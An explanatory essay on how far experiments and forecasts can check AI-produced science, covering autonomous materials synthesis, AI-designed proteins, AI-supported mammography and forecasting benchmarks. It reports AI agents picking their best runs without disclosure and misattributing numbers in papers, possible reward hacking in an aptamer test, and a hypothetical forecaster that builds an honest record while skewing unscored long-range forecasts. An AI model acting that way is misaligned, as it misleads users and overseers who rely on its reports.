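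## How much does a costly experiment settle?

Finding out whether a drug helps patients, or whether a furnace produces a particular crystal, takes an experiment, because a proof or a test suite can't establish either. Experiments cost far more than tests, but unlike checks that rely on someone reading the AI's work, their results don't depend on how convincing the AI's reasoning is. An AI may persuade a reviewer that a protein it has designed will stick to a virus, but its argument doesn't affect whether the protein sticks.

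Only the measurement has this independence. Someone still has to choose the hypothesis, design the experiment and pick the instruments beforehand, then analyse the readings and decide which results to report. AI systems now do all of these jobs, and the user has to trust the AI again wherever its work goes unchecked.

### One compound, from prediction to claim

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders and analyses them without human help. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. One of the 41 was Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. Like every A-Lab target, it went through these steps:

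| Step | Who or what controls it |
|---|---|
| Predict a structure and calculate that it is stable | The Materials Project, a database of computed materials, cross-checked against one from Google DeepMind |
| Choose it as a target | The researchers |
| Propose ingredients and a temperature | Two machine-learning models trained on published recipes |
| Weigh, mix, heat and grind the powders | Robots |
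| Scatter X-rays off the product | The X-ray instrument and the powder itself |
| Decide what the powder contains | Machine-learning models and an automatic fitting program |
| Choose another recipe if the target makes up half the powder or less | A planning algorithm |
| Claim that the compound is new | The researchers |

The AI can't influence the X-ray pattern, which depends on the atoms in the powder and how they are arranged. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at particular angles, and the resulting peaks help identify it. But the A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so its software compared each sample's pattern with one simulated from the predicted structure.

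The tin compound's X-ray pattern matched, but a known substance would have matched too. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, point out that chemists had described a compound of the same four elements, in the same proportions, in the 1980s. Tin and antimony atoms each have fixed positions in the predicted crystal, but are mixed at random across the same positions in the known one. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin and antimony have almost the same number, so the two crystals produce nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's data with the known compound plus tin dioxide.

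The check would accept this particular wrong answer close to 100% of the time, even if the X-ray instrument worked perfectly. Another target, Mg₃NiO₄, was easier to judge. If its magnesium and nickel atoms were in the predicted order, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but it has none. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the A-Lab had made an ordinary mixed oxide of magnesium and nickel, which chemists have studied for years.

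They reviewed 43 compounds, including two that the A-Lab group had made with human help. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 that the group had counted as full successes, and concluded that none of the 43 was new. Their main criticism of the method is that the A-Lab looked for evidence of the target without checking whether known materials could explain the same pattern.

*Nature* later published a correction by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. *Author Correction* says that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The team removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake, and re-examined the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed the re-analysis. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

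These 36 are not the same 36 in which Leeman's group found so many errors, and the two research teams also use different standards. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the powder contains either the ordered version or a partly disordered one, so a compound known since the 1980s can count as a success. This is a reasonable way to measure whether robots can make what researchers ask for, but it doesn't measure how many new compounds they discover, and the critics were right on that question.

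### How many positive results are true?

The A-Lab would have made the same error no matter how many times it measured the powder. Other false results occur by chance, and their number depends on how many hypotheses an AI tests.

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (its threshold). The experiments would give 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64% of the positive results would be true.

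Now suppose the AI runs ten independent analyses of each hypothesis and reports the best. Almost every true hypothesis passes at least once, but so do about 40% of false ones (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

| | One analysis of each | Best of ten analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Positives among 100 true hypotheses | 80 | 100 |
| Positives among 900 false hypotheses | 45 | 361 |
| Share of positives that are true | 64% | 22% |

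Every experiment in the right-hand column could be flawless and every reported number accurate. Even then, readers can correct for the ten analyses only if they know about all of them. They could then ask for a significance threshold of 0.5% in each, which brings the chance of at least one false positive back to about 5% but reduces statistical power.

Ten analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the share would often lie between 22% and 64%. Fresh runs are closer to independent, and AI agents can do many of them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI study of whether agents can automate AI research. The agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result on each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of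 the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators corrected for this selection.

Even one choice in the analysis can decide whether a result near the threshold counts as statistically significant. *MoLRSI* (2026) reports that 17 of 107 antibiotic candidates selected by an AI agent (15.9%) inhibited bacteria at the chosen concentration, compared with 21 of 241 selected by experts (8.7%). The paper includes no test of whether the difference could be due to chance. A standard chi-squared test gives p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but a common correction for small samples raises it to 0.073. Anyone who chose between the two after seeing the data could report whichever result they preferred. The two groups of candidates may also have gone through different laboratory procedures, and no statistical test would correct for that.

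### Laboratory tests of AI-designed proteins

A protein binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target molecule, which is the first thing many drugs have to do. Anthropic had two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, design binders for 16 targets in campaigns lasting 24 to 48 hours. People wrote the general instructions but made none of the design decisions. The models delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two contract laboratories then made every design without changes and tested whether it bound. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* identifies the laboratories as Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience.

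Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets with interpretable measurements. In total, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. Among the designs the models had ranked first, 49% bound.

This arrangement is close to ideal. Claude had to commit to its designs before anyone measured them, and it had no part in the measurement. Anthropic also reports how many designs failed. A reader has to trust the laboratories and Anthropic's report of what they found, but doesn't need to trust Claude's reasons for expecting any design to work.

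The comparison with human designers depends more on trusting Claude. Six of the targets came from design contests that Adaptyv Bio had run. For one of them, TREM2, the company reports that 80% of Claude's designs bound, compared with 38.3% in the contest. Claude's best binders also attached more tightly than the winners of all six contests except the one on Nipah virus. But according to pharmaphorum, Claude had access to the entries for four of the six contests and was told not to use them. The binding measurements can't show whether it obeyed, though comparing its designs with the entries would at least reveal close copies.

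Hit rates from different experiments are hard to compare. pharmaphorum gives 10 to 15% as typical for protein design campaigns, but the rate depends on the target and on what counts as a hit. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes an AI agent's campaign against GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease, for which nobody had reported a newly designed binder. Adaptyv tested 89 designs and classified nine (10%) as binders, but the paper counts only the six that met a stricter cut-off for binding strength, a hit rate of 6.7%. An earlier campaign with 30 designs had produced no hits. That is weak evidence that the earlier method was worse, because a method with a true hit rate of 6.7% would produce no hits in 30 designs about one time in eight.

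A hit can also be misleading because the test may be detecting something else. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target, over three rounds. The test used magnetic beads to pull out strands that bound the protein myoglobin. In the first round, 20 of 196 new designs (10.2%) counted as binders. In the second, only 9 of 244 (3.7%) did, because a control experiment had exposed strands that stuck to the bead material whether or not myoglobin was there. In the third, 184 of 549 (33.5%) did.

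Without that control, the agents could have learned from each round to design strands that stick to beads, which would be a form of reward hacking. An experiment accurately measures what its apparatus tests, but that may differ from what the researchers meant to test. Even if a strand does bind to its target, that is far from enough to show that it can cure a disease.

### The Swedish mammography trial

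The MASAI trial tested AI within Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to one supported by AI. The AI sorted mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They excluded 19 of the 105,934 women.

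The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. This is a good measure for checking AI because a tumour that the AI and the radiologists both missed will keep growing, whatever score the AI gave the image.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. Figures from the oncology news site ecancer imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With counts of this size, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13, so a difference of 11 is unremarkable. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, and the p-value is 0.41.

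The trial leaves open whether AI reduces interval cancers, increases them or makes no difference. At the control group's rate, 100,000 women would have 176 interval cancers, and the confidence interval for AI's effect runs from 62 fewer to 32 more. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) nevertheless reported that researchers had noted "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

The researchers had set out to test only whether AI support was non-inferior, which under the protocol meant that the data could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper end of the interval is 18%, so AI support narrowly passed. Whether a possible increase of 18% is acceptable depends on the benefits. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which matters a great deal where radiologists are scarce.

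Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% (338 of 420), than without it, at 73.8% (262 of 355). Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The counts make the higher sensitivity harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest may be tumours that would have become dangerous years later, and finding those early could save lives. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning tumours that would never have caused harm. If screening in the control group had found 76 more harmless tumours, its sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% without helping anyone.

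Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so AI's effect on both is unknown. Counting deaths would take many more years of follow-up.

### Experiments that run on a computer

When an AI agent does research on a computer, it can control the measurement too. It writes the program that produces the results, the program that scores them and the paper that reports them. A user who wants to check the paper can start by asking where its numbers came from.

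*Into the Unknown* is a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in subjects such as quantum computing and materials science. A model judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions for research integrity, and commentators tended to describe such failures as fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then looked up 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions in the agents' own files. Of these, 45 weren't results but things like chosen settings. The team traced 158 of the other 211 to the right source and found 53 unsupported.

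Of those 53 numbers, 47 did appear in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. Such misattributions made up 81% of unsupported numbers, after adjusting for how the researchers had picked their sample. One paper reported that a quantum circuit grew by a factor of 1.57, but in the files, 1.57 was the number of seconds one step took. Another reported a baseline method's score as that of the agent's new method. The other six numbers didn't appear in the files, though the agent may have calculated them without saving them.

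A program that looks only for the number somewhere in the files is therefore almost useless. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker, which works without a language model:

1. It takes a number from the paper, along with the words around it or the labels of its table row and column.
2. It finds every result file in which the number occurs, allowing for rounding.
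3. It scores how many words the file's label for the number shares with the paper's description.
4. It repeats the search with ten nearby false values. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if the score is high enough and beats the scores of all ten false values.

In one paper, the checker certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits after matching it to a file entry of 0.87487 labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. Another paper's result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify it.

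The checker certified about 23% of the results, and human annotators agreed with 78 of 85 certifications (92%). This agreement is high partly because about 69% of all results in the final test sample were traceable, whether certified or not. A missing certificate is weak evidence that a result is untraceable, because 57% of the uncertified results in that sample were traceable too.

A certificate also doesn't show that the experiment was sound. Suppose an agent accidentally trains a model on the test questions. The model scores 99%, the log and the paper both give that score, and the checker correctly certifies it. But the score is almost no evidence of how the model would do on new questions.

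Mistakes like this do occur. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Belinda Mo (2026) discusses an evaluation of two open-source "AI scientist" systems. Luo and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, found leaks between training and test data, favourable choices of benchmark, misuse of metrics and selection of results after the fact. All four can occur in a paper even if every number is traceable. Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect them, because the finished papers looked fine.

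### Preregistration, raw data and replication

Scientists had ways of dealing with unreliable results long before AI did research, and each removes the need for a different kind of trust.

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the main outcome and the planned analysis before collecting the data. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan instead of trusting that the analyst didn't report the best of ten attempts. MASAI was on a public trial registry, and its protocol named interval cancers as the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have presented the trial as a test of sensitivity, where the p-value was 0.031, and put the unclear result on interval cancers on a later page.

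Registering a plan gives much weaker protection when an experiment takes minutes, because an agent can run it on a computer, see the result and then register a plan that predicts it. Nobody could have done this with MASAI, because the cancers hadn't appeared yet. For computer experiments, someone outside the project can provide similar protection by keeping some data secret and running the agent's final program on it once.

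Readers who have the raw data don't need to trust the analysis. Leeman and colleagues didn't have the A-Lab's original measurements, so they reconstructed them from the published graphs. Their software couldn't pick out the green dots that marked the data, so they added the fitted curve to the plotted errors instead. They could still reinterpret the results, but they acknowledge that their data were worse than the originals. With the raw files, anyone could have tried fitting known compounds to the data within days of publication. Raw data can't show whether the measurement itself was any good, though, because if a robot mixes up two samples, the files will contain accurate measurements of the wrong powder.

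Replication by an outside group is the strongest check, because the group makes its own measurements instead of relying on the original ones. In the earlier example, 64% of the positive results were true. If another group repeats each of those experiments with the same power and threshold and only one analysis, 97% of the results that pass again are true. For the AI that reported the best of ten analyses, the share rises from 22% to 82%.

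The same model predicts that 53% of positive results would replicate if researchers ran one honest analysis per hypothesis, but only 21% would if they ran ten and reported the best. Mo cites a 2015 project in which 36% of psychology studies replicated with a significant result. That figure lies between the two predictions, although low statistical power could produce it without selective reporting.

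Some experiments are easier to repeat than others. Anyone who has the sequence of a designed protein can order a sample and measure it again. Repeating MASAI would take about 100,000 women and several years, and researchers seldom repeat a trial of that size exactly. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by 4%. In the other, in Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, detection rose by 13.8% with AI support. The review gives a combined estimate but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

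An outside group can also repeat the original mistake. A second laboratory that made the tin compound and compared it with the same simulated pattern would have confirmed the A-Lab's claim. To catch the mistake, it would have needed a measurement that can tell whether the tin and antimony atoms are in order. Similarly, rerunning an agent's code with the same settings shows that the agent reported its output correctly, but it also reproduces any leak between training and test data. To find such a leak, somebody has to read the code or rewrite the experiment from the paper's description.

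## What can be known about a forecast before the event?

A forecast can't be scored until its resolution, the event or ruling that decides whether it came true. Researchers can pay to repeat an experiment tomorrow, but they can't pay to learn the result of next year's election early. Scoring a resolved forecast requires no trust in the forecaster. If an AI gave a bill a 90% chance of passing and the bill failed, the quality of the AI's reasoning doesn't affect the score. The trusted base is small: somebody must have recorded the forecast before the event, kept the failures along with the successes, and found out correctly what happened.

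The user of a forecast has usually acted by the time it resolves. A company deciding whether to build a factory may want to know whether a tariff will last five years, but it will get the answer only after the factory is built. Before the event, it can look at the AI's record on other questions and at whether the forecast makes sense, though both require more trust than checking the forecast against the outcome.

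### Scoring a probability

One outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. It is also weak evidence about which forecaster is better. If the event happens, the odds that a forecaster who said 70% knew better than one who said 50% rise by a factor of only 1.4. Outcomes therefore test a forecaster's record over many forecasts much better than they test any single forecast.

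The usual score is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a forecast probability p it is

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an AI believes that an event has a 70% chance. If it reports p, its expected score is

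0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The expected score is lowest when p is 0.7. Reporting 70% gives 0.21, reporting 50% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. Scores that reward honesty in this way are called proper, but some sensible-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, the AI would expect a lower penalty for claiming certainty (0.30) than for honestly reporting 70% (0.42).

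A forecaster is calibrated if events that it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Users can take the numbers at face value only if the forecaster is calibrated, but a calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, since one in five of the favourites won instead of one in ten, but the forecast is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

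### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one is better by 0.02 Brier points on average. That is a meaningful gap, about the size of the one between the best AI systems and the best human forecasters in 2025. On any single question, luck matters much more. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question, the number of questions needed to detect the gap is

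n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many questions. A tournament that adds about 100 questions every four months would take more than two and a half years to reach 780, and by then the AI it tested would probably no longer be in use.

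The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same war are not, because a ceasefire may determine the answers to those about troop movements, the oil price and refugee numbers. If the questions come in groups of ten, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, all 780 together provide only about as much information as 210 independent questions.

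Correlated questions can also rank the wrong forecaster first. Imagine 100 questions about policy after an election that either party is equally likely to win. Each policy has an 80% chance if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster gives every policy a 50% chance and scores 0.25. A gambler answers as if one party is certain to win, expecting 0.16 if that guess is right and 0.52 if it is wrong. The gambler's average of 0.34 is worse, but if a contest has gamblers on both sides, one of them will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to structuring answers to maximise the chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single election decides the ranking.

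### AI forecasters against people

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to series such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

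"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have since resolved, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). With a standard deviation of 0.2, the smallest gap that 57 questions can reliably detect is about 0.07 Brier points, nearly as large as the superforecasters' entire score on them (0.083). The AI systems also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

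Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they do best in teams. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. Its other objection, which matters more for trust, is that ForecastBench's prompts can include the current market price, and an AI can simply repeat it. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

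Dominus calculated what such a copier would score on ForecastBench's index, on which 100 is perfect and constant answers of 50% earn 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

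Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the copier. Dominus's headline, that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price they saw, is too harsh because it tests them against a price ten days newer than the one in the prompt. A copied price can be a good forecast, but a user asking about something with no market, such as a private company's plans, can't rely on a record built largely on copying. The baseline models' drop from 68.1 to 51.5 shows how much may depend on the price.

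The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids part of this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the competing bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, it chose the ten best bots by their results on one set of questions and compared them with ten professionals on 99 others. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did.

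| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. The bots have clearly improved since mid-2025, and the best are now about as good as the professionals on questions that resolve within a few months, although these samples are too small to reveal a small lead for either side.

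This applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 in the summer tournament scored −12.08. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also found a large gap between language models and a prediction market. The average of several models had about twice the market's Brier score, even after the comparison allowed for the market continuing to update after the models had answered.

### Testing on the past

Developers often backtest an AI because waiting for hundreds of forecasts to resolve takes so long. They ask it to "forecast" events that have already happened, as if the date were earlier. This takes an afternoon, but it works only if the AI has no information from after that date.

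Paleka and colleagues describe several ways later information can get into a test, including through the choice of questions. A test set made in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an AI that knows it is being tested in 2025 on settled questions can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

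Search engines can also leak information about later events. They often misdate pages, and even when the dates are correct, the ranking can reflect what happened afterwards. When Paleka's team searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

The AI itself may have learned the outcome from its training data. Testers usually guard against this by using only events after the model's training cutoff, the date when its data is supposed to end, but they depend on the developer to state that date correctly. Paleka's team found that one version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, would give the date of a meeting in mid-November 2023 if the prompt gave a later cutoff. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the meeting in October.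 A model's release date is a safer limit, because a fixed model with no search tool can't have information about events after its release.

Even a faint memory of the outcome improves an AI's score a lot. Suppose an AI with no memory of an event would give it a 60% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.16, where lower is better and 0 is perfect. If a half-remembered article moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04. That is three quarters of the improvement the AI would get from remembering the outcome perfectly. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives the general rule that moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of its Brier score.

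Zhang and Stadie also show that the standard test for leakage doesn't work. Auditors compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if the earlier scores are better. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this comparison on five leading models, using only events after the cutoff, which the models could not have memorised. Four of the five still showed the drop in scores that auditors treat as a sign of leakage. Models have more information about the world near their cutoff than about the world a year later, so their forecasts get worse with time even without leakage. Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. If a model would have done worse on the earlier questions without leakage, leakage could raise its scores there just enough to hide the difference.

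A sudden jump in error at the cutoff can reveal leakage, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually across that date, whereas memorised outcomes stop there. Zhang and Stadie tested this method on models in which they had planted leaks, and it detected them. In current models, it found one clear case of leakage, and no significant leakage in five models that the ordinary comparison would have flagged. The method needs an accurate cutoff date, and it would miss leakage that affects only much older questions.

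### Forecasts over decades

Very few long-range forecasts are precise enough to score and old enough to have resolved. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the best set. Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022.

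On nuclear proliferation, specialists did better than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, they also beat a rule that predicted no change and a rule that used the true base rates. On borders, specialists did slightly worse than everyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on proliferation.

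Skillful forecasts 25 years ahead are possible, at least for slow-moving subjects, but the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in that time, so the specialists' advantage rests on three countries' decisions and on correctly ruling out many others. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose easy questions in a calm period of history.

A newer project aims to test whether accuracy on short-range forecasts is evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, with some questions resolving within three years and others in 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual participants were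 no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so expecting faster progress in every technology would not have fixed their forecasts.

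The participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. A record of good short-range forecasts therefore gave no reason to prefer either the optimists or the pessimists, and nobody will know which view was right until 2100. Short-range skill may still matter for long-range questions, because 38 questions, many about related subjects, may measure skill poorly. If so, the correlation would be close to zero even if the most skilled forecasters did tend towards one view.

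Tetlock's group ran into a similar limit. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave it 18%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007. Over 100 years the two groups gave almost the same figure, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record barely changes the forecast for 2097.

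### Does a short record carry over?

Almost all the evidence that AI forecasts well comes from questions that resolve within months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether the same accuracy would extend to vaguer questions further in the future. A user who relies on this evidence for a question about 2050 is assuming that the accuracy extends that far.

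Using a forecaster's record on short-range questions to judge their long-range forecasts assumes that both require the same ability. On short-range questions, a forecaster does well by knowing the current situation and how often it changes in a month. Over decades, it matters more to know which trends will break, and few short-range questions test this. The 2022 tournament gives some reason for caution, because good forecasters failed to foresee a break in a trend that came within three years.

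The user also assumes that the AI tries equally hard to be right on short-range and long-range questions. A proper score gives an AI that cares about its score a reason to forecast honestly, but not on questions that nobody will score while the AI is in use. An AI can usually tell from the date in a question which kind it is. One that wanted to discourage some policy could answer every question about next month honestly, build an excellent record, and skew only its forecasts for 2050. Testing it on another thousand short-range questions wouldn't expose this, just as random tests wouldn't expose a program that misbehaves only when it receives a secret password. There is no evidence that current AI forecasters do this. But a user can't rule it out from the record, so relying on a long-range forecast requires trusting the AI in a way that checking its score on resolved questions doesn't.

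Human forecasters have the same two problems, but a person's early record can at least help the public judge that person's later forecasts. An AI model will have been out of use for decades by the time its 25-year forecasts can be scored.

### Looking for contradictions

Some checks on a forecast don't require waiting for the event. Suppose an AI gives party A a 40% chance of winning an election, party B 35%, and all the others together 35%. Exactly one of these three outcomes will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. If the AI bought one ticket for each outcome, each paying €1 if that outcome happened, at the prices it considers fair, it would pay €1.10 and collect €1 whoever won.

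Subtracting a third of the excess from each number improves the forecast whoever wins. The numbers become about 36.7%, 31.7% and 31.7%, and the sum of the three Brier scores falls by 0.0033. Like a proof or a factor, the contradiction is a certificate, and anyone can use it to confirm that the forecast is flawed without trusting the AI.

A forecast can be consistent and still be wrong. An AI that gives party A 98% and the other two parties 1% each passes the consistency check because the probabilities add up to 100%, even if it has badly misread the polls. Software can also adjust any set of numbers to add up to 100% without using any information about elections. The check's false acceptance rate for errors such as misread polls is close to 100%.

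Long-range forecasts can be checked by comparing the probabilities given for different dates. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2035 than by 2030, so an AI that gives 30% for 2030 and 20% for 2035 has contradicted itself. Tetlock's group also used a stricter comparison, which assumes the same independent chance each year. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, not the 100% from adding the yearly chances or the 1% from averaging them. People who gave a substantial risk for the first five years mostly raised it too little for 25 years. But the yearly risk may rise or fall, so a forecast that departs from this formula isn't necessarily wrong, though the departure is a reason to ask for an explanation.

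Tetlock and colleagues suggest that more coherent forecasters were also more accurate, because the proliferation specialists came closest to both the formula and the truth. In their regression, though, expertise made no statistically significant difference to how well people followed the formula.

### Earlier events as indicators

Users can also break a distant question into ones that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

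How much such an answer should change the forecasts depends on how much more likely it is if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. Suppose a certain warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. If the sign appears, the odds of catastrophe triple, so the worried group should move from 20% to 43% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.36%. If it doesn't appear, the odds halve, and the groups should move to 11% and 0.06%. Either way, their forecasts would still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

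The 2030 question resolves in the ordinary way and requires no trust in anyone. The 60% and 20% figures do require trust, because they are forecasts about how the sign relates to 2100, and nobody can score them before then. If an AI supplies both those figures and the long-range forecast, a misunderstanding that distorts one may well distort the other. Indicators are most helpful when people who disagree have settled on the figures beforehand.

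### Scoring forecasters against each other

A third substitute is to score a forecast immediately by comparing it with other forecasts. In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, in which each group of skilled forecasters tries to predict the median forecast of another group that it can't communicate with. If each group expects the other to work hard and report sensibly, its best guess about the other's median is usually its own best guess about the event.

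The method rewards whatever the forecasters have in common, including their mistakes. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, but every AI model has drawn on the same excited articles and estimates 40%. Models that predict each other's answers will all give 40% and score very well. A model that correctly estimated 10% would lose points unless it also gave 40%. The method is therefore much riskier for AI models with similar training than for people who reached their views separately.

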